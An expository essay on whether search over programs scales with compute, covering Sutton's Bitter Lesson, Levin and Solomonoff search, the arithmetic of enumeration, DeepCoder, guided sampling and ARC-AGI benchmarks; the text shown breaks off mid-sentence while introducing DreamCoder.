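# Whether search over programs is a general method that scales with compute

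## Sutton's claim and what it means to search over programs

Program synthesis is the branch of computer science that tries to make computers write programs from a statement of what the program must do. Most methods search by generating candidate programs and running each one until one behaves as required. The idea is nearly as old as AI, and so is its main difficulty, which is that the number of possible programs multiplies with every additional instruction allowed.

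Computers have become enormously faster. In 2019 Richard Sutton, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Alberta, argued that the most effective methods are those that can use this speed, and he named two, search and learning. Searching over programs is clearly a form of search, but it is less clear that it keeps improving as computing power ("compute") grows, which is the property Sutton had in mind.

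### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His reason is the falling cost of computation. When the amount of computation is fixed, researchers do best by building in what people know about the problem. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge stops helping or gets in the way. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily in this way".

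His first example is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched through sequences of moves and replies, scored the positions they led to, and chose the move with the best outcome it could force. According to Sutton, researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played.

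Go followed about twenty years later. Early programs used knowledge of the game to search less, and Sutton judges that work irrelevant, or worse, once search ran effectively at scale. Learning also helped, because a program that had learned from playing against itself to estimate which side was winning did not have to play every line to the end. AlphaZero, a system from the AI laboratory DeepMind that learned both games, also learned a policy, which assigns each possible move a probability. The MIT course notes *Introduction to Program Synthesis* describe how AlphaZero builds on Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the more promising moves.

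Deep Blue relied more on human chess knowledge than Sutton suggests. Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, points out that it examined about 200 million positions a second at its peak but scored them with about 8,000 features, many of them from expert analysis. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), credit a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games alongside the parallel hardware. AlphaZero later managed without any such features, which supports Sutton. Nielsen objects that Sutton's word "ultimately" gives no timeframe, and he guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost to Deep Blue in 1997. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) describes how the chess program Stockfish later added a small neural network to an efficient conventional search and overtook Leela, whose learned model was hundreds of times larger.

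In both games, unlike in most problems, the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, and a program can check them as often as needed with almost no compute. Rogers (2026), in slides on language models, objects that Sutton's analogy depends on this easily obtained information and works poorly for human language. Program search is closer to the games because running a short program takes very little compute, but someone still has to specify what the program should do.

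### A program search by hand

*Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) characterises a synthesis system by the kind of specification it accepts, the space of programs it searches and its search technique. The search technique has two components, an order of search and a checker that runs each candidate program and compares the result with the specification.

Suppose a specification has two examples, in which "dac" must become "ca" and "bea" must become "ba". The search space is every chain built from three operations: *reverse* the string, *sort* its letters alphabetically, and *drop* the first letter. The search tries shorter chains first and orders chains of equal length by the sequence in which the operations are listed here. The checker runs each candidate on "dac", then on "bea" if the first answer is right.

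| Candidate | Program | "dac" becomes | "bea" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | reverse | "cad" | not run |
| 10th | drop, reverse | "ca" | "ae" |
| 24th | sort, reverse, drop | "ca" | "ba" |

None of the three one-step programs works. Among the nine two-step programs, "drop, reverse" satisfies the first example but fails the second. The search succeeds at the 24th candidate, which removes the alphabetically last letter and writes the others in reverse alphabetical order.

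Two examples do not prove that this is the intended rule. "Keep only the letters before d, in reverse alphabetical order" also fits both, but on "fgb" it gives "b" where the program gives "fb". The search could not find that rule, because the three operations cannot express it. The same ambiguity arises on a larger scale in real systems. FlashFill is a Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column from a few examples. Gulwani and his co-authors write that if the only example turns "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", millions of programs in FlashFill's search space may fit, and most of them do something the user did not want.

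A specification can also be a logical formula, a text in ordinary language or a slower program that already does the job. People add their own knowledge most directly when they choose the space of programs to search. *DeepCoder* (2016) notes that most research uses a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language with operations suited to one kind of problem, because a full language such as C++ enlarges the space and complicates the search. Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, counts the use of a DSL as an advantage because people can build their insights about likely solutions into the language. The three string operations are a crude example of this, since whoever chose them already knew the answer.

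Trying the shortest programs first is only one possible order. A search can also work backwards from the desired output, alter promising candidates at random, or use a learned model to predict which programs are likely to be right. Even plain enumeration can skip redundant programs. Reversing a string twice changes nothing, for example, so a search can discard that pair of steps and every longer program it would have built on them. The enumerator in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) keeps only one shortest program from each group that behaves alike.

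Deep Blue could score unfinished chess games and use the scores to guide its search, but unfinished programs are much harder to score. In the example, *sort* is the right first step and turns "dac" into "acd", while *reverse* is a detour but gives "cad", which looks closer to the target "ca". *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in full programming languages, where changing a single character can completely alter a program's behaviour and a partial solution gives little sign of whether it is on the right track.

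### Contest problems and coloured grids

Most of the evidence on how program search responds to compute comes from two kinds of test. The older kind is the programming contest, in which contestants typically get five to ten problems and about three hours. Each problem has a description several paragraphs long and one or more example tests, which pair an input with the correct output. Contestants send their programs to a server, which runs them on hidden tests and reports whether they passed. Wrong submissions carry a penalty.

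"Backspace", a medium-difficulty problem that Li and colleagues reproduce, shows what this involves. Someone types a string letter by letter and may press Backspace in place of any letter, which deletes the last remaining letter. The program must decide whether this can produce a given second string. For example, "ababa" can produce "ba" but not "bb". The strings can be up to 100,000 letters long and the program has two seconds, so a program that tries every combination of key presses would be logically correct but would exceed the time limit.

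Contests thus have two checkers, a weak one that contestants can use freely and a strong one that they can use only sparingly. Li and colleagues use two measures that reflect this difference. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled programs is correct. A stricter measure allows only ten submissions chosen from the *k* samples, so the system has to both find a correct program and select it. Even hidden tests can miss errors. In earlier collections of contest problems, the researchers found false positive rates of 30 to 60%, meaning that wrong programs often passed every test. They added tests in their own collection, which reduced the rate to 4%.

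The other test is ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task has at least two demonstration pairs of input and output grids, and usually about three. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten values, which people see as colours. The solver must infer the rule and has two attempts to produce the exact output grid for each of one or more test inputs.

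The *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competition, includes a small task in which each demonstration starts with a two-by-two grid containing one coloured cell and ends with that colour filling the grid. The rules "fill the grid with the one colour present" and "fill the grid with the highest-numbered colour" both fit the demonstrations and give the correct answer on the test grid, so a program that is wrong in general can still be marked correct.

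ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025 with the same format as version 1 but harder tasks. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit them into matching holes. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025) wanted tasks less open to brute-force program search, and they confirmed that every task in the evaluation sets had been solved by at least two members of the public. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the average human time as about 30 seconds for a version 1 task and 5 minutes for a version 2 task, although *ARC-AGI-2* reported 2.7 minutes for the latter. Scores can come from public tasks, a private set for the competition, or a semi-private set, which may leak because the organisers use it to test commercial models.

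Unlike programming contests, where every entry must be a program, ARC lets researchers test whether writing and running programs gains anything over direct prediction. An ARC answer is a grid, and only the grid is scored. A solver can search for a program that reproduces all the demonstrations and run it on the test input, or a model can output the grid directly.

### What would count as scaling

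"Scale arbitrarily" could mean several things, and for program search they come apart. Three questions separate them:

1. Do results keep rising as compute grows?
2. How much does each doubling of compute buy?
3. How much human knowledge must people build in, and for how wide a range of problems?

Exhaustive search passes the first almost by definition. If a program that meets the specification exists in the space, the search will reach it, and more compute means reaching it sooner. (A correct answer is a slightly different matter, since a longer search also turns up more wrong programs that happen to fit the examples.)

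How much compute the search needs is a separate question. In the string example, each additional step triples the number of programs of that length. Returns in this field are often log-linear, meaning that every doubling of compute adds about the same number of percentage points. Steady gains therefore require exponentially more compute, even though they appear as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. If a doubling adds two points, adding twenty takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the compute. A laboratory might use that much compute once for an important theorem, but never for a routine task.

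The knowledge built into a language also affects how much compute the search needs. A language with three string operations can be searched quickly but solves almost nothing else. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) uses a hand-made language of 41 operations and leaves open whether a better set exists. With 41 operations there are 68,921 three-step programs, compared with 27 for three operations. A designer can therefore use more compute to search a broader language or save compute by narrowing it, and a good score on one benchmark doesn't show which the designer did.

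There is a serious case that program search is just what Sutton meant. Generating and checking programs needs no theory of how people solve the problem, and the same procedure works wherever a checker exists. Compute also keeps getting cheaper, by a factor of a hundred every decade since 1940 according to *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024). The designers of ARC-AGI-2 dismissed tasks that brute force can solve as giving no signal about progress towards general intelligence, which is close to what chess researchers complained about in 1997. They may be right about intelligence, but it does not follow that the search will stop working.

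The opposite answer is that program synthesis is a hand-built method that eventually fails because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length (the combinatorial explosion). If compute grows a hundredfold per decade, ten years of progress lets an exhaustive search over 41 operations reach programs little more than one step longer. Knoop and Chollet themselves hold that this exponential growth rules out brute force, and they estimate that beating ARC-AGI-1 by sampling programs from a language model would have taken over 100 million programs per task. The languages used to write the programs also fit poorly with Sutton's argument. He lists objects and symmetries among the things researchers should stop building into their systems, but ARC Prize recommends a domain-specific language (DSL) with operations such as rotation and mirroring.

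The second answer looks right about exhaustive search, but it is weaker against a search that tries programs in a good order. *MADIL* (2025), an ARC solver that prefers models giving a short description of the task, reports an average search depth of 17 in a space that grows exponentially with depth, far beyond what enumeration could cover. Knoop and Chollet would also keep program search, but they want a learned model to narrow the options, much as a chess player's intuition picks out a few moves to calculate. Sutton's Go example already paired search with learning in this way, so a learned guide fits his argument. His essay cannot settle how far such a guide reduces the number of programs a search must try, or whether people have to build a new one for each kind of problem.

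## 1960s to 2016: universal search, enumeration and the arithmetic of the explosion

The number of programs a search has to try depends on the order it tries them in, and choosing a good order seems to require some knowledge of the problem. In the 1960s and early 1970s, two mathematicians worked out what a search can achieve without such knowledge. Their work is the best argument that program search is a fully general method. It also shows that this generality requires so much computation that designers of practical systems have been looking for ways to avoid it ever since.

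### Weighting programs by length

Ray Solomonoff wanted a general rule for predicting how a sequence of symbols continues. His paper *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) proposed four models, one of which bases the probability of a sequence on the length of the programs that print it. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) motivates the idea with a string of one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips produce this string with probability 2^-100, about 10^-30, the same as any other string of that length. Yet anyone who sees it will suspect a simple rule, because a very short program can print it.

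To turn this into a number, imagine a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and choose its program by flipping a coin for every bit. A particular program of 10 bits then comes up with probability 2^-10, or one in 1,024. The probability of an output *x* is the sum over all the programs that print it:

m(x) = sum of 2^(-length(p)) over every program p that outputs x

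A 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit program. To keep the total weight from exceeding one, no complete program can be the beginning of another. Hutter and colleagues trace the idea to Epicurus, who held that we should keep every explanation consistent with the evidence, and to Occam's razor, which favours the simplest.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly. Some programs never stop, and no general method can tell which ones, so the only way to approach the sum is from below, by running more programs for longer. In practice this means searching for short programs that reproduce the data, without ever knowing whether a longer search would have found a shorter one.

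### Levin's universal search

A short program may run forever, so ordering programs by length alone doesn't give a workable search. Leonid Levin, working with Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow, also took running time into account. His 1973 paper on search problems states that every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a small added term, a theorem reproduced in *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011). Levin published it without explaining the method. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalls that Kolmogorov found the idea too abstract, and that it was published only because Levin, in trouble with the communist authorities, was hurrying to publish everything he had.

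The survey *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the method with a small case. Someone has two algorithms for a problem and does not know which is faster. Running both at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the better one alone. Levin search does the same with all programs. There are infinitely many, so they cannot have equal shares, and each program *p* gets a fraction 2^(-length(p)) of the time. On an ordinary computer the search proceeds in rounds:

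1. Set a time budget T, starting at one step.
2. Run each program p for at most T × 2^(-length(p)) steps, including the time to check its output.
3. Stop if an output passes the checker.
4. Otherwise double T and start again.

Suppose an 8-bit program solves the problem in 50 steps. Its share of the time is 1/256. When T is 8,192 it gets 32 steps, which is too few. In the next round it gets 64 steps and succeeds. All the rounds together have taken at most 32,767 steps. If all programs run side by side, without restarts, the bound that Hutter (2002) gives in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* is simpler:

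total time ≤ 2^(length(p)) × (running time of p + time to check its answer)

This holds for every program that solves the problem, including programs nobody has thought of. For example, when searching for the prime factors of a large number, we can quickly check a proposed answer by multiplication. If a fast factoring algorithm exists but remains undiscovered, Levin search already matches its speed up to a constant factor, which depends on the algorithm's length but not on the size of the number. People have to supply only a fast checker, so it is hard to imagine a more general method by Sutton's standard.

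The problem is the constant, which includes a factor of 2^L because there are 2^L binary strings of length L and the search gives them all equal time. Calling the search "optimal up to a constant" therefore leaves the combinatorial explosion in a part of the formula that theorists usually ignore. Each doubling of compute lets the search reach programs one bit longer.

At eight bits per character, a 500-bit program is about 63 characters of text. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite". He also estimates that a computer with the mass of the Sun, running at the maximum speed physics allows for its mass, might in one minute find a 200-bit program that takes 10^20 steps to run. A 300-bit program of the same kind would remain out of reach for centuries.

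Hutter found an algorithm that reduces the multiplicative factor to 5. It searches for proofs that programs are correct and fast, then spends most of its time running the program with the best proven time bound. But the explosion remains in an additive constant, an initial delay that doubles with each extra bit in the length of the proof.

Levin himself doubts that the constants must be enormous, though he admits that this is only a feeling. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and still find proofs of hard theorems, so they probably contain an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. Every bit that a programming language wastes doubles the search time, so the language would have to be very concise. The argument is also a large concession, because a language in which the useful programs are short already contains knowledge about which programs are useful.

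In the mid-1980s, Solomonoff's *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* made that knowledge explicit by replacing the weight 2^(-length) with any probability that a candidate is right. It compares the search to a gambling house where every bet has the same prize but its own price and chance of winning. The cheapest way to win, on average, is to place the bets in order of chance divided by price, highest first. In a program search, time replaces price, so the search needs about time *t/P* to find a solution that takes time *t* and has probability *P*. Solomonoff called this ratio the problem's "conceptual jump size", according to Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*.

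If the probabilities contain everything anyone knows about the problem, no other search can beat this one by more than a small factor. Solomonoff warned that this did not solve AI, because someone still has to supply the knowledge, a task he compared to turning a human expert's knowledge into rules. The alternative is to learn the probabilities from earlier problems. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) restates Levin's bound for language models and describes learning as a way to shrink the exponent.

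### A universal search on a real computer

In the early 2000s, Schmidhuber ran a search of this type on a personal computer and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2^n - 1 moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. Planning programs of the time, which searched through sequences of moves, tended to fail above 15 disks.

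A search through programs has a large advantage on the Towers of Hanoi, because a short program that calls itself generates all of the moves. But with a language of about 70 instructions, a week of computing did not get beyond three disks. Schmidhuber then had the system start with an easier task, writing *k* 1s followed by *k* 2s, which also has a short recursive solution. The system solved this in about a third of a day, and some three days later it found a ten-instruction Hanoi solver that worked for any number of disks. The solver's first three instructions made the parts of the earlier solution more probable, which sped up the search roughly a thousandfold. In four days the system tested 94 billion beginnings of programs.

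The experiment also shows how much the choice of language matters. The core of the solver is seven instructions long, so it has a probability of about 9 × 10^-14 if all 73 instructions in the final language are equally likely. If a designer used hindsight to cut the language to seven instructions, the probability would be 1.2 × 10^-6, about 13 million times higher. Schmidhuber estimates that the computer could then solve the ten-disk puzzle in under an hour without first learning from an easier task. The smaller language would no longer have been universal, so he did not use it. But he did supply instructions for moving a disk and swapping pegs, and he raised their probability by hand.

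### What enumeration costs

Most practical systems search over operations instead of bits, but the arithmetic is the same. If each step of a program can be any of *b* operations, there are *b^n* programs of *n* steps. A search that can afford C candidates gets to the length at which *b^n* = C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = log C / log b

With 20 operations, log 20 is about 1.30 in base 10. A billion candidates reach 9 / 1.30, or about 6.9 steps, and a trillion reach 12 / 1.30, or about 9.2. A thousand times the compute has bought 2.3 steps. (Programs shorter than *n* add only about 5% to the count, so the formula can ignore them.)

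| Operations to choose from | Steps reached with a billion candidates | Steps reached with a trillion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.9 | 25.2 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| 73 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

In this formula, the length of program a search can reach grows only with the logarithm of compute. But with a budget of a billion candidate programs, a designer can add 12 steps to that length by cutting the language from 20 operations to 3, provided the smaller language can still express the answer.

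Real programs are usually trees, because an operation such as addition takes two inputs and each can be a whole expression. The course notes *CSE 291* count the expressions in a language with one variable and one operation that joins two expressions. If there are N expressions up to a certain depth, allowing one more level brings the total to N² + 1, so the totals run 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, 458,330. Deeper trees also contain many more symbols, so the number of expressions still grows only exponentially with the number of symbols.

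The formula also suggests where log-linear returns could come from. Suppose the shortest solution is seven steps long for 5% of a benchmark's problems, eight steps for another 5%, and so on. With 20 operations to choose from at each step, each doubling of compute extends the search by 0.23 steps and adds about 1.2 percentage points to the score. The score climbs steadily on a logarithmic chart even though the search is blind. A rising line is therefore weak evidence that a method has escaped the explosion, and the slope and the length of the programs it finds are better evidence.

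### How practical synthesizers reduced the cost

Designers of synthesizers have three ways to make *b^n* smaller. They can lower *b*, shorten *n*, or use human knowledge to do either.

Discarding programs that duplicate the behavior of others, such as those that reverse a string twice, lowers the effective *b*. A bottom-up search, which builds large expressions from smaller ones, can do this without a description of the operations. MIT's *Lecture 3* explains that the search only has to run the expressions and keep one of any two that give the same outputs on all the example inputs, even if they would differ on other inputs.

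*Oriented Metrics for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (Meyer and Tepe, 2025) measures how much removing duplicate programs shrinks the search on a small task. The program must turn "POPL_Conference" into "POPL" and "Rennes_City" into "Rennes", using only operations that join strings and replace one piece of text with another. The shortest solution has seven symbols. There are 4,352 programs of that size, and 119 remain after the search removes duplicates. Between three and seven symbols, the full count grows about fourfold per symbol and the reduced count about 1.9-fold. These rates are rough because the sizes are small and the growth is uneven, but they suggest that removing duplicates lowers the base of the exponential.

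The pruned search still grows exponentially, and according to MIT's notes, even aggressive pruning rarely gets it beyond "a handful of terms". It also fails in languages where an instruction can change stored data, because the same expression may then give different results in different places. It is harder to spread over many machines because it has to store what it has already built. Random sampling needs no such storage and runs easily in parallel, but it could not compete with enumeration in the experiments in Matricon's *Domain Agnostic Techniques for Scaling Up Program Synthesis* (2024).

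Enumeration is particularly weak at finding unknown numbers. If a program adds some 32-bit constant to its input, there are over four billion constants to try. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can treat the constant as an unknown. Given an example in which 5 becomes 17, it immediately finds that the constant is 12. Chaudhuri describes how a synthesizer can extend this to whole programs by translating both the space of programs and the specification into one large constraint. The solver can then look for an input outside the examples on which the resulting program fails, add that input to the examples and try again.

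Constraint solving doesn't change *b* or *n*, but it can rule out huge numbers of programs without running them. People have to describe each operation in logic, and the solver can still take exponential time in the worst case. Chaudhuri adds that logical pruning has limited value when the specification constrains the program only loosely, as a few examples often do.

A sketch reduces *n*, the number of symbols the search must find. The programmer writes part of the program and leaves holes for the search to fill. In one of MIT's problems, the task is to multiply every number in a range from *a* to *b* by *c* and return the new lower bound. The answer is "if *c* > 0 then *a* × *c*, else *b* × *c*", which has ten symbols. With 20 choices for each symbol, there are about ten trillion combinations. If the programmer knows enough to write everything except the condition, the search has to find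 only three symbols, which allow 8,000 combinations.

Sometimes the search can divide the problem into parts. On the same task, it can find that *a* × *c* is right for some examples and *b* × *c* for the rest, then look for a condition that separates them. That makes three searches for three symbols each, or about 24,000 combinations. Working backwards from the output has a similar effect. If the target is "POPL" and the search already has a program that outputs "PO", it only has to find one that outputs "PL" and join the two. The numbers of combinations for the parts are added instead of multiplied, a reduction that no realistic increase in compute could match. But this works only if the task splits into parts whose solutions the search can check separately.

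Narrow languages can lower *b* and shorten *n* together. UC San Diego's *big ideas program synthesis* uses the typical spreadsheet task of turning "Nadia Polikarpova" into "Nadia". In a small language for text, the program "take the input from position 0 to the first space" is six symbols long, because the language has one operation that finds a character and another that cuts out a piece of a string. FlashFill depends on this approach. Matricon remarks that most computer users have used FlashFill or Google's SmartFill without knowing that it was program synthesis.

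Lecture notes from CMU describe restricting the space of programs, by a sketch, a grammar or a DSL, as a key principle behind the scaling of many modern techniques. "Scaling" here means handling larger problems of a kind the search's designers had in mind. More compute would not help FlashFill with a task its language cannot express.

### Why chess search scaled

The number of possible chess games also grows exponentially with their length. A position offers about 35 legal moves on average, more than the 20 operations in the example. A game lasts around 80 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player), which gives roughly 10^123 possible games. Deep Blue succeeded using search despite this growth, so exponential growth alone does not make search fail.

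At its peak speed, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes. With 35 moves per position and no pruning, that is enough to search just under seven half-moves ahead. Chess programs search deeper by using alpha-beta pruning: once the program finds a reply that refutes a move, it can ignore all the other replies to that move, because the opponent needs only one. If the program looks at the best moves first, it examines roughly the square root of the full number of positions. This cuts the effective number of moves per position from 35 to about 6, so the same 36 billion positions reach almost 14 half-moves.

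Even with perfect pruning, a chess search given a thousand times the compute can look only about four half-moves further ahead. The same increase lets a search over programs built from 20 operations reach programs 2.3 steps longer, or more if it discards duplicates. The difference in growth rates is too small to explain why chess search beat the world champion while program search filled in spreadsheet columns.

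The larger difference is that an incomplete search is useful in chess but usually not in program search. Deep Blue looked a dozen or so half-moves ahead, used its evaluation function to estimate who was winning, played one move and searched again from the new position. It never had to search to the end of the game, and each additional half-move tended to improve its choice a little. A program search that reaches nine steps when the solution needs ten has usually found nothing of use. It also can't commit to a first instruction and continue from there without some way to judge whether that instruction was good.

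In Schmidhuber's Towers of Hanoi experiments, the checker reported success only when all the disks had reached the last peg, so a program missing one instruction scored the same as nonsense. More examples or tests give a finer score, but the score can mislead. A program can get every example right by printing stored answers, without implementing the rule. Another program may contain nine of the ten correct instructions and fail every example because the missing one comes first.

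Genetic programming relies on such scores. It keeps a pool of programs, scores them on the task, and makes new ones by changing the better programs at random (mutation) or exchanging parts between them (crossover). Researchers have used the method since the 1980s. Schmidhuber, who was promoting a rival approach, criticized it because most implementations did not even allow loops or recursion, many searched very small spaces, and the ways of making new programs never improved with experience. A random change to a working program usually breaks it, which is one reason modern evolutionary systems have a language model write the changes instead.

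Meyer and Tepe come closer to an evaluation function in the chess sense. In their conference and city task, the search can keep an intermediate program only if its output still contains the target text. If the target is "Rennes", the output "Rennes_City" passes because a later step can still cut it down, but "Ren" fails. One candidate removes "_Conference" but not "_City", so it gets half of the examples right. The search marks it as useful, treats it as a single symbol from then on, and soon wraps a second replacement around it. The search considers 39 programs in all.

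Across their benchmarks, this and related techniques made the solver 42 times faster than the same solver without them. At 20 choices per step, that speedup lets the search go about one and a quarter steps deeper in the same time. The distance measure also has to suit the operations. For a task that ends by joining strings, a useful intermediate result is a piece of the target, so the preference must be reversed. The wrong measure would have discarded the solution to the conference task. Meyer and Tepe designed three measures for strings and four for sequences of bits, and their solver runs several in parallel because there is no way to know in advance which one will fit. Deep Blue's builders could spend years on evaluating positions in a single game, but a general program search would need a new evaluation for every kind of data.

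## 2016 to 2022: learned guides, learned libraries and brute force on ARC

Solomonoff's rule for ordering a search requires an estimate of how likely each candidate is to be right. From 2016 on, researchers trained neural networks to make these estimates from the examples in the specification. Such a network is called a guide, because the search uses its estimates to choose which operations to try first. A second idea from the same years was to have a system add useful pieces of old programs to its own language as new operations. But a search that used neither idea won the first public ARC contest, in 2020.

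### How a guide changes the exponent

Suppose a guide builds a program one step at a time and gives the right step probability *q* each time. It gets all *n* steps right with probability q^n, so a search that samples programs from the guide needs on average

samples = (1/q)^n

A blind choice among *b* operations has q = 1/b, which brings back the b^n of exhaustive search.

| Probability of each right step | Average samples for a 20-step program | Extra steps from 1,000 times the compute |
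|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (blind choice among 20) | about 10^26 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | about 1 million | 10 |
| 0.8 | 87 | 31 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 135 |

A thousand times the compute lets a search try a thousand times as many candidates, whatever the program's length. A better guide changes the base of the exponential, so it helps more on longer programs. Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of about 12,000 for a 20-step program and about 146 million for a 40-step one. The number still grows exponentially with length, and at *q* = 0.8 a 100-step program takes about five billion samples.

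Real guides are better at some steps than others, and one bad step can greatly increase the number of samples needed. If a guide gives the right step probability 0.8 nineteen times and 0.001 once, the average rises from 87 samples to about 69,000. If it gives a right step probability zero, sampling will never produce that program. But most problems have more than one correct program, which makes the search easier than the formula implies.

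### DeepCoder

*DeepCoder* tested a neural guide on a small language for lists of integers. The language has 34 building blocks, including *sort*, *reverse* and *filter*, and small functions such as "multiply by 4" that other operations apply to every number in a list. One example program keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the list. Given a list containing -17, -3, -5, -9 and -8 along with some positive numbers and a zero, it returns -12, -20, -32, -36, -68.

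Someone who saw only the two lists could guess much of this program, because the outputs are all negative, divisible by 4 and in descending order. *DeepCoder* trains a network to recognise such clues. Given five input-output examples, the network estimates the probability that each building block appears in the program, without predicting where.

The search first tries every program it can make from the most probable building blocks. If none works, it adds the next most probable one and starts again. Search time grows roughly as b^n, where b is the number of building blocks and n is the number of steps in the program, so searching for a five-step program with 10 building blocks is about 450 times faster than with all 34.

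A 2013 system had learned from 280 hand-made problems and relied on clues that its designers wrote. DeepCoder's designers could generate millions of training problems by enumerating programs in its language and running them on suitable inputs. Learning replaced the handwritten clues, but people still designed the language and deliberately chose operations whose presence a network could predict from examples.

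In the main test, the network had trained on four-step programs and the search had to find 100 five-step programs in a space of about 10^10 programs. The table gives the time limit per problem that each method needed to solve a given share of the 100 problems. Searches without the network used the average frequency of each building block.

| Search method | 20% solved | 40% solved | 60% solved |
|---|---|---|---|
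| Adding building blocks gradually, no network | 8,181 s | over 10,000 s | over 10,000 s |
| The same with the network | 9 s | 264 s | 4,640 s |
| Depth-first search, no network | 163 s | 2,887 s | 6,832 s |
| The same with the network | 24 s | 514 s | 2,654 s |

*DeepCoder* reports speed-ups of up to 907-fold, from 8,181 seconds to 9, but the largest is measured against a slow baseline. Depth-first search, which follows one partial program as far as it can before trying another, needed only 163 seconds without any network. The speed-up of the best guided method over the best unguided one shrinks as the problems get harder, from 18-fold for the easiest fifth of the problems to 11-fold at the 40% mark and 2.6-fold at the 60% mark.

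Going from three steps to five enlarged the search space from about two million programs to ten billion, or roughly seventyfold per step. At that rate, an 18-fold speed-up adds less than one step to the search, and even a 907-fold speed-up would add only about 1.6 steps.

The researchers also trained a network to write the whole program, symbol by symbol, but this was much slower than using a network to guide a search. On three-step programs, it needed a time limit of 292 seconds to solve 20% of the problems, while guided enumeration needed 1.3 milliseconds.

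DeepCoder solved a few problems from real programming contests, but only the simplest kind. Its language had no explicit loops and could not express many solutions. Its examples used integers up to 256 in magnitude, so they probably revealed more about the program than typical examples do.

### The best way to use a guide

DeepCoder's two search methods gained very different amounts from the same network. In *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search*, Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues (2021) worked out how a search should use a guide whose probabilities are correct. They judged a search by the average number of programs it tries before reaching the right one. The best search by this measure tries each program once, from most to least probable. It reaches a program with probability *P* within 1/*P* tries, because at most 1/*P* programs can be at least that probable.

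Sampling takes more tries than testing programs in order of probability because it can draw the same program more than once. If a guide accurately gives one program a probability of 0.81 and 19 others a probability of 0.01 each, testing them in order takes 2.9 tries on average. Sampling usually finds the most likely program on the first draw when that is the answer, but it needs 100 draws on average when the answer is one of the others. Its overall average is 20 draws. With an accurate guide, this average always equals the number of possible programs, so it is infinite when there are infinitely many.

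Sampling each program in proportion to the square root of its probability fixes this. In the example, the search then draws the most likely program 32% of the time instead of 81%, and the average number of tries falls to 7.8. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that no other way of sampling needs fewer tries on average.

They then compared search methods on 137 list-processing tasks, all with the same trained network and a limit of 100 seconds and a million programs per task. Their own method, Heap Search, tries programs in order of probability and solved 97 tasks. An older method, A*, tries the same programs in the same order but generates them about six times more slowly, and it solved 85. DeepCoder's method of gradually adding building blocks was the fastest, at about 75,000 programs a second, nearly twice the rate of Heap Search, but it solved only 4 tasks. That method needs a network that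 predicts which building blocks a program contains, as DeepCoder's own network did, and the network used here predicted something else. A search can evidently waste much of its compute by trying programs in the wrong order.

The same experiments bear on whether program search can use modern hardware, which offers more processors rather than much faster ones. Fijalkow and colleagues split the space of programs into parts that were equally likely, according to the guide, to contain the answer, and gave each processor one part. With three times as many processors, square-root sampling generated 2.8 times as many programs. Program search can therefore use parallel compute with little loss, as Sutton's argument requires. But in a blind search with 20 operations, tripling the number of candidates extends the search to programs only about a third of a step longer.

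### DreamCoder and learned libraries

A guide reduces the number of choices worth trying at each step, while a library reduces the number of steps. For example, the string language has three operations, *reverse*, *sort* and *drop* (which removes the first letter). Suppose the task is to remove the last letter of a string, sort the rest and remove the last letter again, so that "cbad" becomes "ab". The shortest program is "reverse, drop, sort, reverse, drop, reverse", which is one of 729 six-step programs.

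Suppose a fourth operation, *drop-last*, stands for "reverse, drop, reverse". The program becomes "drop-last, sort, drop-last", and there are only 64 programs of three steps. But for a five-step program that doesn't use *drop-last*, the extra operation raises the number of candidates from 243 to 1,024, so a library function is worth having only if it makes enough programs shorter.

DreamCoder, a system that Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) describe in *DreamCoder*, learns a library and a guide together. It repeats a cycle of three stages:

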